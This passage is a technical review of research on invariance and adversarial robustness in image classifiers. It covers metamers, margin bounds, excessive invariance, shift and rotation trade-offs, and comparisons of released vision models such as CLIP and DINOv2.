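For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the alignment was 0% with the plain search and 21% with the human-leaning one. An adversarially trained VGG-16 went from 0.25% to 41%. With the adversarial search, nearly every network scored close to zero, and the best reached 14%. The gaps between networks also depended on the search. Two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-18 and an Inception-v3, scored 63% and 23% with the plain search but 79% and 65% with the human-leaning one. The paper recommends the plain search for comparing networks,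 because the human-leaning one overstates alignment and the adversarial one gives nearly all networks very low scores. Feather and colleagues took the same view and avoided smoothing in their main experiments. When they did add it, the metamers of a standard network became easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained network, so smoothing can't account for the benefit of adversarial training.

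These percentages come from LPIPS, an automatic estimate of how similar two images look, which runs the images through a network tuned on human similarity judgements. LPIPS and paid volunteers ranked the networks in a similar order, but their percentages were far apart. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, volunteers matched 99.5% of the constructed images to the original rather than to the noise, while LPIPS matched 54%. LPIPS is therefore good enough for ranking networks but poor for measuring how human-like any one of them is.

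Results were much the same with different random starting images and different images to match, both in the STIR experiments and in the comparison with people. But these searches all use gradient descent, and Feather and colleagues caution that it may not sample evenly from all the inputs that match. It could run into quirks more readily in some networks than in others, which would then look like a difference in invariance.

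*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for matching images without gradients and compares them with ordinary metamers. Its images were further from the originals than metamers were, at every depth. For late layers of standard networks, they were also far easier for other networks to recognise. The same late layer can therefore yield noise under one search and recognisable pictures under another. Unrecognisable metamers still prove that a network has invariances that people lack, but they don't establish what share of its invariances people lack. A comparison between two pretrained networks is fair only if the same search produced the inputs for both.

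## What invariance guarantees and when it does harm

If the features g(x) are exactly invariant to a transformation t, the whole network is too, because the classifier h receives only g(x), so h(g(t(x))) = h(g(x)). But an invariant network need not have invariant features, as the swapped-inputs example showed. Kvinge and colleagues prove both statements and note that the guarantee requires exact invariance, which trained networks generally lack. So in practice it matters how far the features can move before the label changes.

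### How far the features can move

In most image classifiers the last layer is linear. It gives each class i a score s_i = w_i·g(x) + b_i, where w_i is a list of weights, one per feature, and b_i is a constant. The network picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it prefers class i ("dog") to class j ("cat") by a gap m = s_i − s_j, and tilting the picture moves the representation by Δ = g(t(x)) − g(x). The constants stay the same, so the new gap is

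m + (w_i − w_j)·Δ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so tilting can shrink the gap by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖·‖Δ‖. The label therefore cannot flip from i to j as long as

‖Δ‖ < m / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

If the gap is 3 and the weight difference has length 2, the prediction survives any feature change shorter than 1.5. With more than two classes, the smallest limit across the rival classes applies. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) states the same bound for changes to the pixels, where the divisor is the fastest rate at which the gap can change near the image. This rate is much harder to find for a whole network than for one linear layer, so researchers usually estimate it.

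Sensitivity alone does not show whether a network is within the limit. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.2 and unrelated pictures lie 10 apart, so tilting a picture moves its features by 2 on average. If the gap is 3 and the weight difference has length 2, the limit is 1.5, and a movement of 2 is too large for the guarantee. If the gap is 5, the limit is 2.5, and a movement of 2 cannot change the prediction, although the sensitivity is the same. Sensitivity is also an average, so a guarantee for a particular terrier depends on how far tilting moves that terrier's features.

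The bound assumes the worst case, in which Δ points in the opposite direction to w_i − w_j. If Δ is at right angles to w_i − w_j, their product is zero and the gap doesn't change, however long Δ is. A dog-or-cat classifier has only one weight difference, so 2,047 of the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's representation have no influence on the label. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the weight differences span at most 999 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,049 in which the features can change without affecting the label. Euclidean distance includes changes in all 2,048 dimensions, so a network can be very sensitive to tilting by this usual measure and still label every tilted image correctly.

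### Is invariance necessary for robustness?

Nanda and colleagues claim that a highly invariant representation is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, though they present this as an intuition, not a theorem. They split robustness into two requirements, that outputs are correct and that they stay the same under irrelevant changes. A constant network shows why invariance is not sufficient, because its outputs never change but are not generally correct.

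Robustness requires a network to give the same label to a photo of a terrier and a tilted copy, but it doesn't require the features to be the same. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for how dog-like the animal is and one for the angle of the picture, and the classifier puts no weight on the angle. The classifier is as robust to tilting as it can be, yet the representation changes with every tilt. This representation would also be more useful than an invariant one for drawing boxes around dogs, because the right box depends on the angle.

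Features are exactly invariant to a transformation if and only if every linear classifier built on them is. If tilting a picture of a terrier changes its features by some Δ, however small, then a linear classifier with its weights along Δ and its threshold halfway between the two representations gives the two pictures different labels. This matters for a pretrained extractor because its makers can't know which classifiers, or heads, people will attach. But people train heads on data, and a head trained to tell dogs from cats is unlikely to put much weight on the angle unless, say, most of the cats in its training set were photographed at a slant. Features with low sensitivity to tilt make it less likely that tilting a picture will change its label, but a network can be robust without them.

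If the features are exactly invariant to a set T of transformations, these transformations preserve the true label, and the network classifies the original image correctly, then it also classifies every transformed copy correctly. Results for approximate invariance are consistent with this. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that networks with built-in rotation equivariance were significantly less vulnerable than ordinary networks to attacks that use geometric transformations, on three image datasets. Neither the guarantee nor these results cover changes outside T.

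### Features that ignore too much

A network can also be invariant to changes that should alter its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this problem using an oracle, such as a person, who always gives the true label. A change to an input is semantic if it changes the oracle's label and a nuisance if it doesn't. Excessive invariance is invariance to semantic changes. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input that has been changed so that the oracle's label is different but the network's activations are the same.

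To find such examples, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image network that can also run in reverse. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second picture but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked for almost any pair of images, both on ImageNet and on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits.

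The invertible network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly lower than a ResNet-18's 30.4% but higher than a ResNet-50's 24.7%. Using gradient descent to match the scores approximately produced the same failure in a ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

The activations that stayed fixed were the class scores. In the invertible network, the activations that the classifier ignored still contained information about the class, and a second classifier trained only on them did better than the original. The representation as a whole had lost nothing, which matters for pretraining because a new head could have recovered what the old one overlooked. Ordinary networks do discard information, and the unrecognisable metamers from their late layers suggest that some of it matters to people.

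Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability. Once a few features predict the labels well, using the others doesn't lower the loss further. They added an easy clue to the MNIST training digits, either a single pixel whose position indicated the class or a background texture matched to the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training digits, but its error rate on the test digits was 74% with the pixel removed and 88% with the textures scrambled.

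Their remedy adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while the network is trained to make it fail. This pushes all the information about the class into the scores. With the new loss, mixing in another digit's ignored numbers changed a digit's style but not its identity. In the tests with planted clues, the invertible network's error fell from 57% to 35% for the pixel and from 74% to 60% for the textures. The network still misclassified more than a third of the digits when one pixel was missing. The guarantee behind the method also assumes that a shift in the data never makes the ignored numbers more informative about the label.

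### Defences that make it worse

Whether adversarial training is desirable depends on whether a small change to an input can change its true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show that it can in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose a certain handwritten 3 becomes a 5 after a change of size ε*. A network that keeps its label under every change up to some size larger than ε* must call that 5 a 3. If it keeps its label only under changes smaller than ε*, an attacker can still look for larger changes that fool it but don't change the true label. No choice of size avoids both problems unless the measure of size agrees with human judgement, putting every picture of a 3 closer to the original than any picture of another digit. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

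They then made digits of this kind. For each of 100 MNIST test images, an algorithm searched for the most similar image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used the difference to alter the original. One version was designed to change as few pixels as possible. Another could change any pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Attacks that changed few pixels succeeded on 55% of digits, and the successful ones changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. With the 0.4 limit, the automatic attacks succeeded on 37% of digits and the handmade ones on 88%.

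Tramèr and colleagues then tested the networks on the digits that people had relabelled. An undefended ResNet-18 matched people's labels on 80% of the digits with few changed pixels, while five defended networks matched them on 27% to 58%. For perturbations of size 0.4, the undefended network matched 51% of the labels and the defended ones 8% to 27%. Training against larger perturbations steadily reduced agreement with people, and even training against perturbations smaller than 0.1 led to lower agreement than no defence.

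One of the defences came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no alteration of up to 0.4 per pixel could change the network's correct label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched what people now saw in only 63% of cases. On the handmade ones it was right 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof is correct, but the invariance it guarantees is a mistake for many of these digits.

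Such networks still do well on ordinary test digits, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how uniform the dataset is. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and small changes to an image barely affect it. A network can rely on such overly robust features without losing test accuracy. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data weakened some of these features, so the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

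Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern with a different network. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked digits from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered accuracy on digits that Tramèr's group had altered by hand from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once gave 79% and 71%, a less severe trade-off, but required human labels. When the algorithm supplied the labels, further training of the undefended network cut its accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. These results only partly confirm the earlier ones, because they use the same dataset and the same handmade test digits. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem on natural photographs too, where a change of a given size can be invisible or can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, but they did not train networks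 to test this. They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks could be made strongly robust.

This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable to people, because the two results concern different inputs. Tramèr and colleagues looked at final labels for pictures very near the original, whereas the metamer search can reach any picture whose features match. They also mention work by another group in which adversarially trained networks rarely gave nearly the same scores to pictures of different things. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that sensitivity to small changes and invariance are separate properties even in a single matrix A. The largest singular value of A, the most it stretches any direction, determines how much it can magnify a small change, while its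 smallest singular value and the directions it maps to zero determine what it ignores. For example, a matrix that copies the first of two numbers and drops the second never magnifies a change, but it ignores every change in the second number.

### Naming the transformations

A defender of invariance can reasonably reply that it is desirable only for transformations that preserve the label, so any claim that a network should be invariant must specify the set T of transformations. Nanda and colleagues limit their claim to "irrelevant" changes for this reason. On this view, Tramèr's defended networks had the wrong T, a ball of small perturbations, some of which turn one digit into another.

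The reply is right but incomplete. Which transformations belong in T depends on the task. A six turned upside down is a nine, for example, so Kvinge and colleagues leave nines out of their rotated digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove why T is also hard to specify by a rule such as "all changes smaller than ε". And even a network that is invariant to exactly the right transformations can do worse in other respects as a result.

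### Shifts, rotations and attacks

Invariance to shifts can reduce robustness to adversarial attacks, even though shifting an object in an image doesn't change its class. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) show this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* with an example of two images, each in its own class. One is a white dot on grey and the other a black dot on grey. If the white dot has the value 1, the black dot −1 and the background 0, the images are 2 apart, so a linear classifier can separate them with a margin of 2.

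If the classifier must also give the same label wherever the dot sits, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other, the margin shrinks. Singla and colleagues prove that such a linear classifier can separate the classes only by overall brightness, the sum of the pixels divided by √d, where d is the number of pixels. This is 1/√d for the white dot and −1/√d for the black dot, so the margin is 2/√d, or about 0.07 for a 28 by 28 image. An attacker can then flip the label by changing every pixel very slightly. They also prove that certain infinitely wide convolutional networks behave the same way on this example, and real trained ones did too.

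In an experiment on MNIST, a network with a single convolutional layer became more shift-invariant as more padding was added around the images. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with the most. The more shift-invariant the network was, the less robust it was to attacks. Among the large networks compared, AlexNet, an older network, was the least shift-invariant and the most robust. But AlexNet differs from the others in many ways, so the padding experiment, which kept to one design, is much better evidence.

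A last experiment shows that shift invariance doesn't always make a network less robust. When the training examples were random vectors at right angles to each other, a successful attack on the shift-invariant network needed an average change of only 0.03, against 0.11 for a fully connected one. When the examples were sine waves of different frequencies, the shift-invariant network was more robust, at 0.27 against 0.13. A shifted sine wave is still a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so adding all the shifts doesn't fill the space between the classes. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance does harm when it shrinks the margin. This fits the bound above, which has the margin in its numerator.

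Rotations raise a similar problem. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves for a simple artificial task that robustness to small pixel noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts are nearly mutually exclusive. A classifier can resist the noise by relying on one strong feature, but an attacker can then hide that feature among the rest by moving it. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues prove a trade-off for random rotations, which are closer to what happens in practice. In their artificial data, one feature agrees with the label with probability p, and many others are each only slightly informative. A classifier with accuracy a on randomly rotated inputs has accuracy at most 1 − a(1 − p)/p under attack. If p is 0.7 and a is 97%, that is about 58%.

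They also trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each version on attacked, ordinary and randomly rotated pictures. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Training | Attacked | Ordinary | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 92.9 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 0.0 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial | 44.9 | 80.1 | 33.1 |
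| Adversarial, then rotations | 0.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 45.8 | 81.0 | 33.2 |
| Both at once | 32.8 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 37.2 | 66.6 | 63.0 |

A network trained for robustness to rotations or to attacks loses that robustness when it is then trained for the other kind. Training for both at once keeps some of each but cuts ordinary accuracy to 55%. Kamath and colleagues propose raising the range of rotations and the strength of the attack in steps, which recovers a good part of the loss (last row). The table doesn't show that rotation training by itself reduces robustness to attacks, since the standard network had almost none at this attack strength. Better evidence for that comes from a separate measurement, in which the average distance from a picture to the nearest change of label shrank as the range of training rotations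 grew.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues later found that equivariance can improve robustness. They added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to small convolutional networks and attacked them without any adversarial training. Networks that ran these layers in parallel with ordinary ones were more robust than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a network with only equivariant layers kept 65% accuracy under a strong attack of up to 0.01 per pixel. Other arrangements of the same layers did badly. On corrupted pictures that were also attacked, the design with rotation layers averaged 13.6% accuracy, against 7.3% for the ordinary network, but adding scale layers lowered it to 3.0%. Their theory shows that the robustness bound is the same for every rotated copy of a picture, but not that equivariance makes the bound larger.

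The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. Kamath and colleagues held the architecture fixed and increased the rotations in training, while Wang and colleagues changed the architecture. Kamath and colleagues also tested rotation-equivariant networks, which lost robustness to attacks as training made them more invariant. Robustness seems to depend on how the method used to achieve invariance affects the margin, which a sensitivity score doesn't show.

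### When the invariant part is not enough

Even without an attacker, invariance can reduce accuracy by removing information that a task needs, as it did in a pretraining experiment described later. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of the problem in medical scans. The team wanted networks that trace organs or tumours in one type of scan and still work on another, for instance after training on CT and testing on MRI. They used a frozen pretrained extractor, anatomix, whose features stay nearly the same across scanners and scan types. With heavy data augmentation in both cases, networks trained on those features alone did no better overall than networks trained on the raw scans.

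Their explanation uses entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the correct answer Y. Let X_s be the stable features and X_u the raw scan, whose relation to the answer varies with the hospital or machine. If the scan holds anything useful that the stable features lack, then in every environment e

H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s),

so a predictor that sees only the stable features hits a ceiling. The inequality follows almost directly from the assumption. It also describes the best possible predictor for environment e, and a network trained elsewhere may not come close to it, because the raw scan can mislead as well as inform.

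Feeding the network both the raw scan and the stable features from anatomix beat the stable features alone on three of six datasets and lost on the other three. The network relied heavily on the raw scan, which was the easier guide during training. Diaz and colleagues then hid random parts of the combined input during training, so that the network had to learn to use both. With the best hiding rate for each dataset, this beat the stable features alone on all six, by 0.5 to 5.9 points on the Dice score, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the traced outline overlaps the true one. On the test scans it scored 67.5 for abdominal organs after the switch from CT to MRI, against 57.4 for training on the raw scans alone. Replacing anatomix with an extractor not designed for stability lowered the scores on four of the six datasets. This suggests that the invariance helped, as long as the network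 also had access to the information that the stable features left out.

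## Evidence from comparing many released models

Theory does not establish how often invariance and robustness go together in the networks people use. Companies and universities have released hundreds of trained image networks, and the easiest way to find out is to compare them. A researcher can download the networks, score each for invariance, measure its accuracy on shifted pictures, and check whether the networks that do well on one measure also do well on the other. Because this requires no training, the study can include networks that few laboratories could afford to build. But the researcher does not control how the networks differ from one another, and this causes most of the difficulties described below.

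Studies of this kind usually report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how well two rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 ImageNet networks in this way. They introduced the score called effective invariance, or EI, which uses only a network's outputs. Take an image and a transformed copy. Let p be the probability that the network gives to its preferred class for the original, and p′ the same for the copy. Then

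EI = √(p · p′) if the preferred class is the same for both, and 0 otherwise.

If a network classifies an upright image of a terrier as a dog with probability 0.9 and the rotated image as a dog with probability 0.4, the score for that image is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If it classifies the rotated image as a cat, the score is 0, regardless of its confidence. The network's score is the average over all test images. A higher score means more invariance, or less sensitivity, and computing it requires no labels.

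EI's confidence term solves a problem Kvinge and colleagues encountered, in which an untrained network looked highly invariant because its outputs hardly changed. With 1,000 classes, such a network gives each class a probability of about 0.001, so its EI is also about 0.001. Deng and colleagues make a similar argument against the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their example, a network's predicted class stays the same in two cases, one with high confidence and one with low confidence. The low-confidence case is more invariant by the divergence (0.019 against 0.076, where lower means more invariant), but the high-confidence case is more invariant by EI (0.630 against 0.112).

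Under a strict definition of invariance, a network that gives exactly the same low-confidence answer to both pictures is perfectly invariant, yet its EI is low. EI therefore combines invariance with confidence, so correlations with EI may not reflect invariance alone.

Deng and colleagues tested 150 networks from one public library. One hundred were trained only on ImageNet's standard training set of 1.2 million photographs. Fifteen also learned from a large pool of unlabelled images, and 35 were pretrained on far larger collections, such as ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images) or Google's internal JFT-300M. The designs ranged from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate them to one another. The networks were tested on eight sets of pictures: the ImageNet validation set, three versions of the re-collected ImageNet test set (ImageNet-V2),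 sketches, heavily blurred photographs, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. The transformations were rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which need no blending of neighbouring pixels, and conversion to greyscale.

EI correlated strongly with accuracy. For rotation, r was mostly above 0.9. For greyscale, r was above 0.84 on the plotted test sets and reached 0.94 on the renditions, where colours are often unusual. A separate collection of 90 CIFAR-10 networks gave similar results. The relation also held for a single network across test sets. Each of six networks was more accurate on the corrupted versions of ImageNet where its EI was higher, with r above 0.9 for every network. Someone with unlabelled pictures from a new camera could therefore use EI to guess how well a network will do on them.

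The correlation is a little weaker on the two hardest sets, ImageNet-A and the blurred photographs, where 83 of the networks scored below 20%. On these sets r still exceeded 0.88, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. Most of the networks trained only on ImageNet cluster at low accuracy, while those trained on more data are spread along the line. Much of the high r on these sets therefore comes from the difference between the two groups.

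### More data against more augmentation

The networks trained on more data generally had both higher EI and higher accuracy. To compare networks of the same design, Deng and colleagues examined 17 ResNet-50s, 14 trained on ImageNet with strong data augmentation and three trained on more images. The augmented networks followed the general trend on the ordinary test set and the renditions. On ImageNet-A, the augmented networks departed from it, but the three trained on more data did not. Deng and colleagues conclude that more data seems to work better than augmentation, but say this needs a fuller experiment.

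Five of the 14 "augmented" networks were adversarially trained, which is quite different from recolouring or mixing images. Two of the three networks with more data were trained as students of a teacher network, so their training differed in more than the number of images. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified them. Other ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet are at a disadvantage on this test because they are likely to share some of those mistakes, while networks trained on other images are less likely to.

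### How much of the score is accuracy and confidence

Some of the correlation between EI and accuracy follows from arithmetic. If a network correctly labels a fraction a of the pictures and a fraction b of their transformed copies, it must be right on both versions of at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the pictures, so it gives the same answer to both versions of those pictures. A network that is 90% accurate on upright pictures and 85% accurate on rotated ones therefore gives the same answer at least 75% of the time, regardless of how invariant its features are.

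In a comparison of self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on the ordinary validation set and on ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A. Four of the eight test sets in the EI study are the validation set or versions of ImageNet-V2, so a high correlation on them shows that EI tracks ordinary accuracy and adds little about robustness. The other four sets are more informative, but the study correlates EI with raw accuracy on them rather than with effective robustness, the part of that accuracy that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict.

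On those harder sets, the result also depends heavily on how one scores invariance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated with accuracy at −0.86 on the validation set, which is the expected sign because a low divergence means high invariance. On three harder sets the correlations were −0.17, +0.13 and −0.30, while those for EI stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Deng and colleagues explain that networks spread their probabilities thinly over the classes on hard pictures, so two predictions look alike even when the preferred class has changed. That is a fair criticism of the divergence, but it also means that the strong relation between invariance and accuracy is specific to EI. Among the other scores they tried, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities and the drop in accuracy after the transformation both did poorly on shifted data. Checking only whether the class stayed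 the same did better, though not as well as EI.

They also tested confidence alone, and reported that it did not correlate strongly with accuracy on shifted data. Two of the same researchers later got a more favourable result in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which compared 173 ImageNet networks and 89 networks that, like CLIP, match pictures to text. For each network, they averaged the probability it gave its top class over a shifted test set. This average, which requires no transformed pictures, ranked the networks by accuracy with a ρ between 0.71 and 0.88 on six test sets. Accuracy on unshifted data ranked them well on ImageNet-V2 (0.95) but badly on the others (0.45 to 0.64).

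When Tu and colleagues also took into account whether a network spread its predictions over the classes in about the right proportions, the average ρ rose to 0.95. This combined measure appears to predict as well as EI without measuring invariance, though the two studies used different networks. Confidence can also fail badly, with a ρ of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise. So EI may well contain information that confidence lacks, but the 150-model study doesn't show how much of EI's success comes from invariance.

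EI also doesn't directly measure representations, which can change a great deal without affecting a network's outputs. The study is evidence that accurate networks have stable, confident outputs.

### Invariance inside released models

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's representation of an image changes when the image is edited. It tested four versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and two versions of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images without labels. The nine edits included JPEG compression, brightness changes, fog and several kinds of blur. For each image, the researchers applied an edit at five evenly spaced strengths, computed the representations and scaled each to length 1. The score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. It is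 0 if the edit never moves the representation and 1 if the representations spread evenly around the whole sphere.

As expected, the classifiers tended to be less accurate on pictures with a larger radius, meaning those whose representations moved more. The relationship was roughly linear, and a line fitted on half of the pictures predicted accuracy on the other half well. The edits lowered accuracy substantially. For example, glass blur (which looks like frosted glass) cut the ImageNet accuracy of a large CLIP model from 68.4% to 59.0%. For the largest DINOv2 model with a linear probe, the worst edit was defocus blur, which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 82.2%.

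The results on scale fit the common claim less well. Each family used the same pretraining data for its small and large models, so differences in data do not confound comparisons of size within a family. Larger DINOv2 models had more stable representations than smaller ones, while larger CLIP models generally had less stable ones. Both families also include a ViT-L/14 vision transformer. The DINOv2 version was more stable than the CLIP version under six of the nine edits, although it had seen about a third as many images. Its average radius was 0.146 against CLIP's 0.108 under defocus blur, but 0.038 against 0.084 under JPEG compression.

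Sensitivity is divided by the typical distance between unrelated pictures, but Liu and colleagues' radius is not. Scaling every representation to length 1 removes differences in magnitude, but a network that places all pictures close together on the sphere will still have a small radius for every edit. This makes the comparisons between CLIP and DINOv2 unreliable, and to some extent those between model sizes. It doesn't affect the relation between radius and accuracy within one network.

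### Pretraining on more images

Djolonga and colleagues studied scale more systematically by training the networks themselves. They pretrained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, on subsets of ImageNet-21k ranging from about 1 million images to the full 13 million, and separately on JFT. They tried several training lengths for every dataset size to separate the effect of more images from that of longer training. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it on images from shifted distributions.

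Increasing both the training data, from 1 million to 13 million images, and the training length, from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps, cut the larger network's error on shifted data by 20% to 30% in relative terms. An error rate of 50%, for example, would fall to between 35% and 40%. At a fixed training length, more data always helped. With fewer than the full 13 million images, however, the longest schedule gave lower accuracy than a shorter one, probably because of overfitting. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger network cut errors by a further 5% to 20%. Gains were much smaller on ordinary ImageNet pictures than on shifted ones, which suggests some effective robustness, though this was not computed.

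*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* introduces SI-Score, a test set of 611,608 pictures made by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 nature backgrounds. One part varies the object's size from 1% to 100% of the picture, another places it at each of 441 positions, and a third rotates it in steps of 20 degrees. For each position, the paper divides a network's accuracy there by its accuracy at the positions where it did best. With more pretraining data, accuracy near the edges of the picture caught up with accuracy in the middle. Accuracy also became more even across angles and sizes, with the biggest gains for small objects. Both effects were stronger in the larger network. The paper takes this more even accuracy as evidence that more data makes networks more invariant.

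Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on released networks in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They placed 3D models of objects from 54 categories on photographic backgrounds to make over 7 million images, varying each object's pose, size, position, lighting colour and background. They trained a new classifier on each of 11 pretrained networks, or fine-tuned the whole network, using objects in a standard setting. They then tested the networks on unseen objects, first in the standard setting and then with one factor changed.

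Linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 42 points when the pose changed, 26 when the background changed, 23 for size, 6 for position and only 2 for lighting colour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that shifting and recolouring training images, a standard form of augmentation, prepares models for changes in position and colour, but that no simple change to the pixels imitates an object turning in space.

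Four of the designs came in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and the other on ImageNet-21k's 14 million. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the five factors, in percentage points.

| Network | Probe, 1.2 million | Probe, 14 million | Fine-tuned, 1.2 million | Fine-tuned, 14 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 24.2 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
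| Vision transformer | 20.6 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 15.6 |
| iBOT (a vision transformer pretrained without labels) | 23.6 | 24.6 | 22.3 | 17.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data makes networks substantially more robust. Six of the eight comparisons support this conclusion, and two go slightly the other way. Much larger datasets added little further robustness. CLIP, pretrained on 400 million images, lost 19.2 points with a probe and 18.3 after fine-tuning, no better than several of the networks pretrained on 14 million. They also tested two CLIP models without any further training, one of them pretrained on 2 billion images. The extra images helped with backgrounds and lighting, but when the pose changed, the larger-data model lost 16 points and the other lost 14.

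Falls in accuracy are hard to compare when networks start at different accuracies. With a probe, MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, lost the least, only 7 points, but it had started at 21% and could not fall far. After fine-tuning, it started at 73% and lost 30 points. Another of the study's conclusions, that fine-tuning makes networks less robust than probing, also depends on MAE. The average fall over all 11 networks was 19.8 points with a probe and 20.4 after fine-tuning. Without MAE, the averages are 21.0 and 19.4, which reverses the conclusion.

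They then varied the objects during training. Showing every object in varied poses narrowed the gap slowly, and changes in pose and size still caused large losses when half of the training pictures were varied. When only half of the categories were varied, accuracy on the other categories was about 50 points worse, more than twice the loss with no variation at all. Only categories very similar to the varied ones lost less accuracy. The networks had not learned a general invariance to pose, and may have learned instead to treat an odd pose as a sign of one of the varied categories.

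### Thirty-six models and 22 billion images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 released networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured robustness to corruption, occlusion and changes of style, using the same "attacks" on every network: random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness; two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image, like those in some CAPTCHAs; objects cut out and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds; the standard corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich; and artistic renditions. Despite the title, they did not search for adversarial perturbations, and they note that attacks using a network's gradients remain to be tested.

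Their score is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly and then gets wrong after the change, averaged over the six categories. They fitted a line to the 36 points and found that this failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

These two estimates overlap because bigger networks usually train on more data. In this collection, the correlation between network size and amount of training data was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, the effect of network size barely changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points per tenfold increase. The data ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, a little over four tenfold increases, so the estimated effect of data across the whole range fell from about 13 points to about 2.

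The smaller estimate is not clearly the right one. Another analysis separated networks trained on images scraped from the web from those trained on other collections. Within each group, the failure rate fell by 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data, but at any given dataset size the web-trained group failed about 7 points more often. Combining the groups hides part of the benefit of data because the largest datasets are mostly scraped from the web. The estimated effect of ten times more data therefore ranges from 0.5 to 4.4 points, depending on the adjustments.

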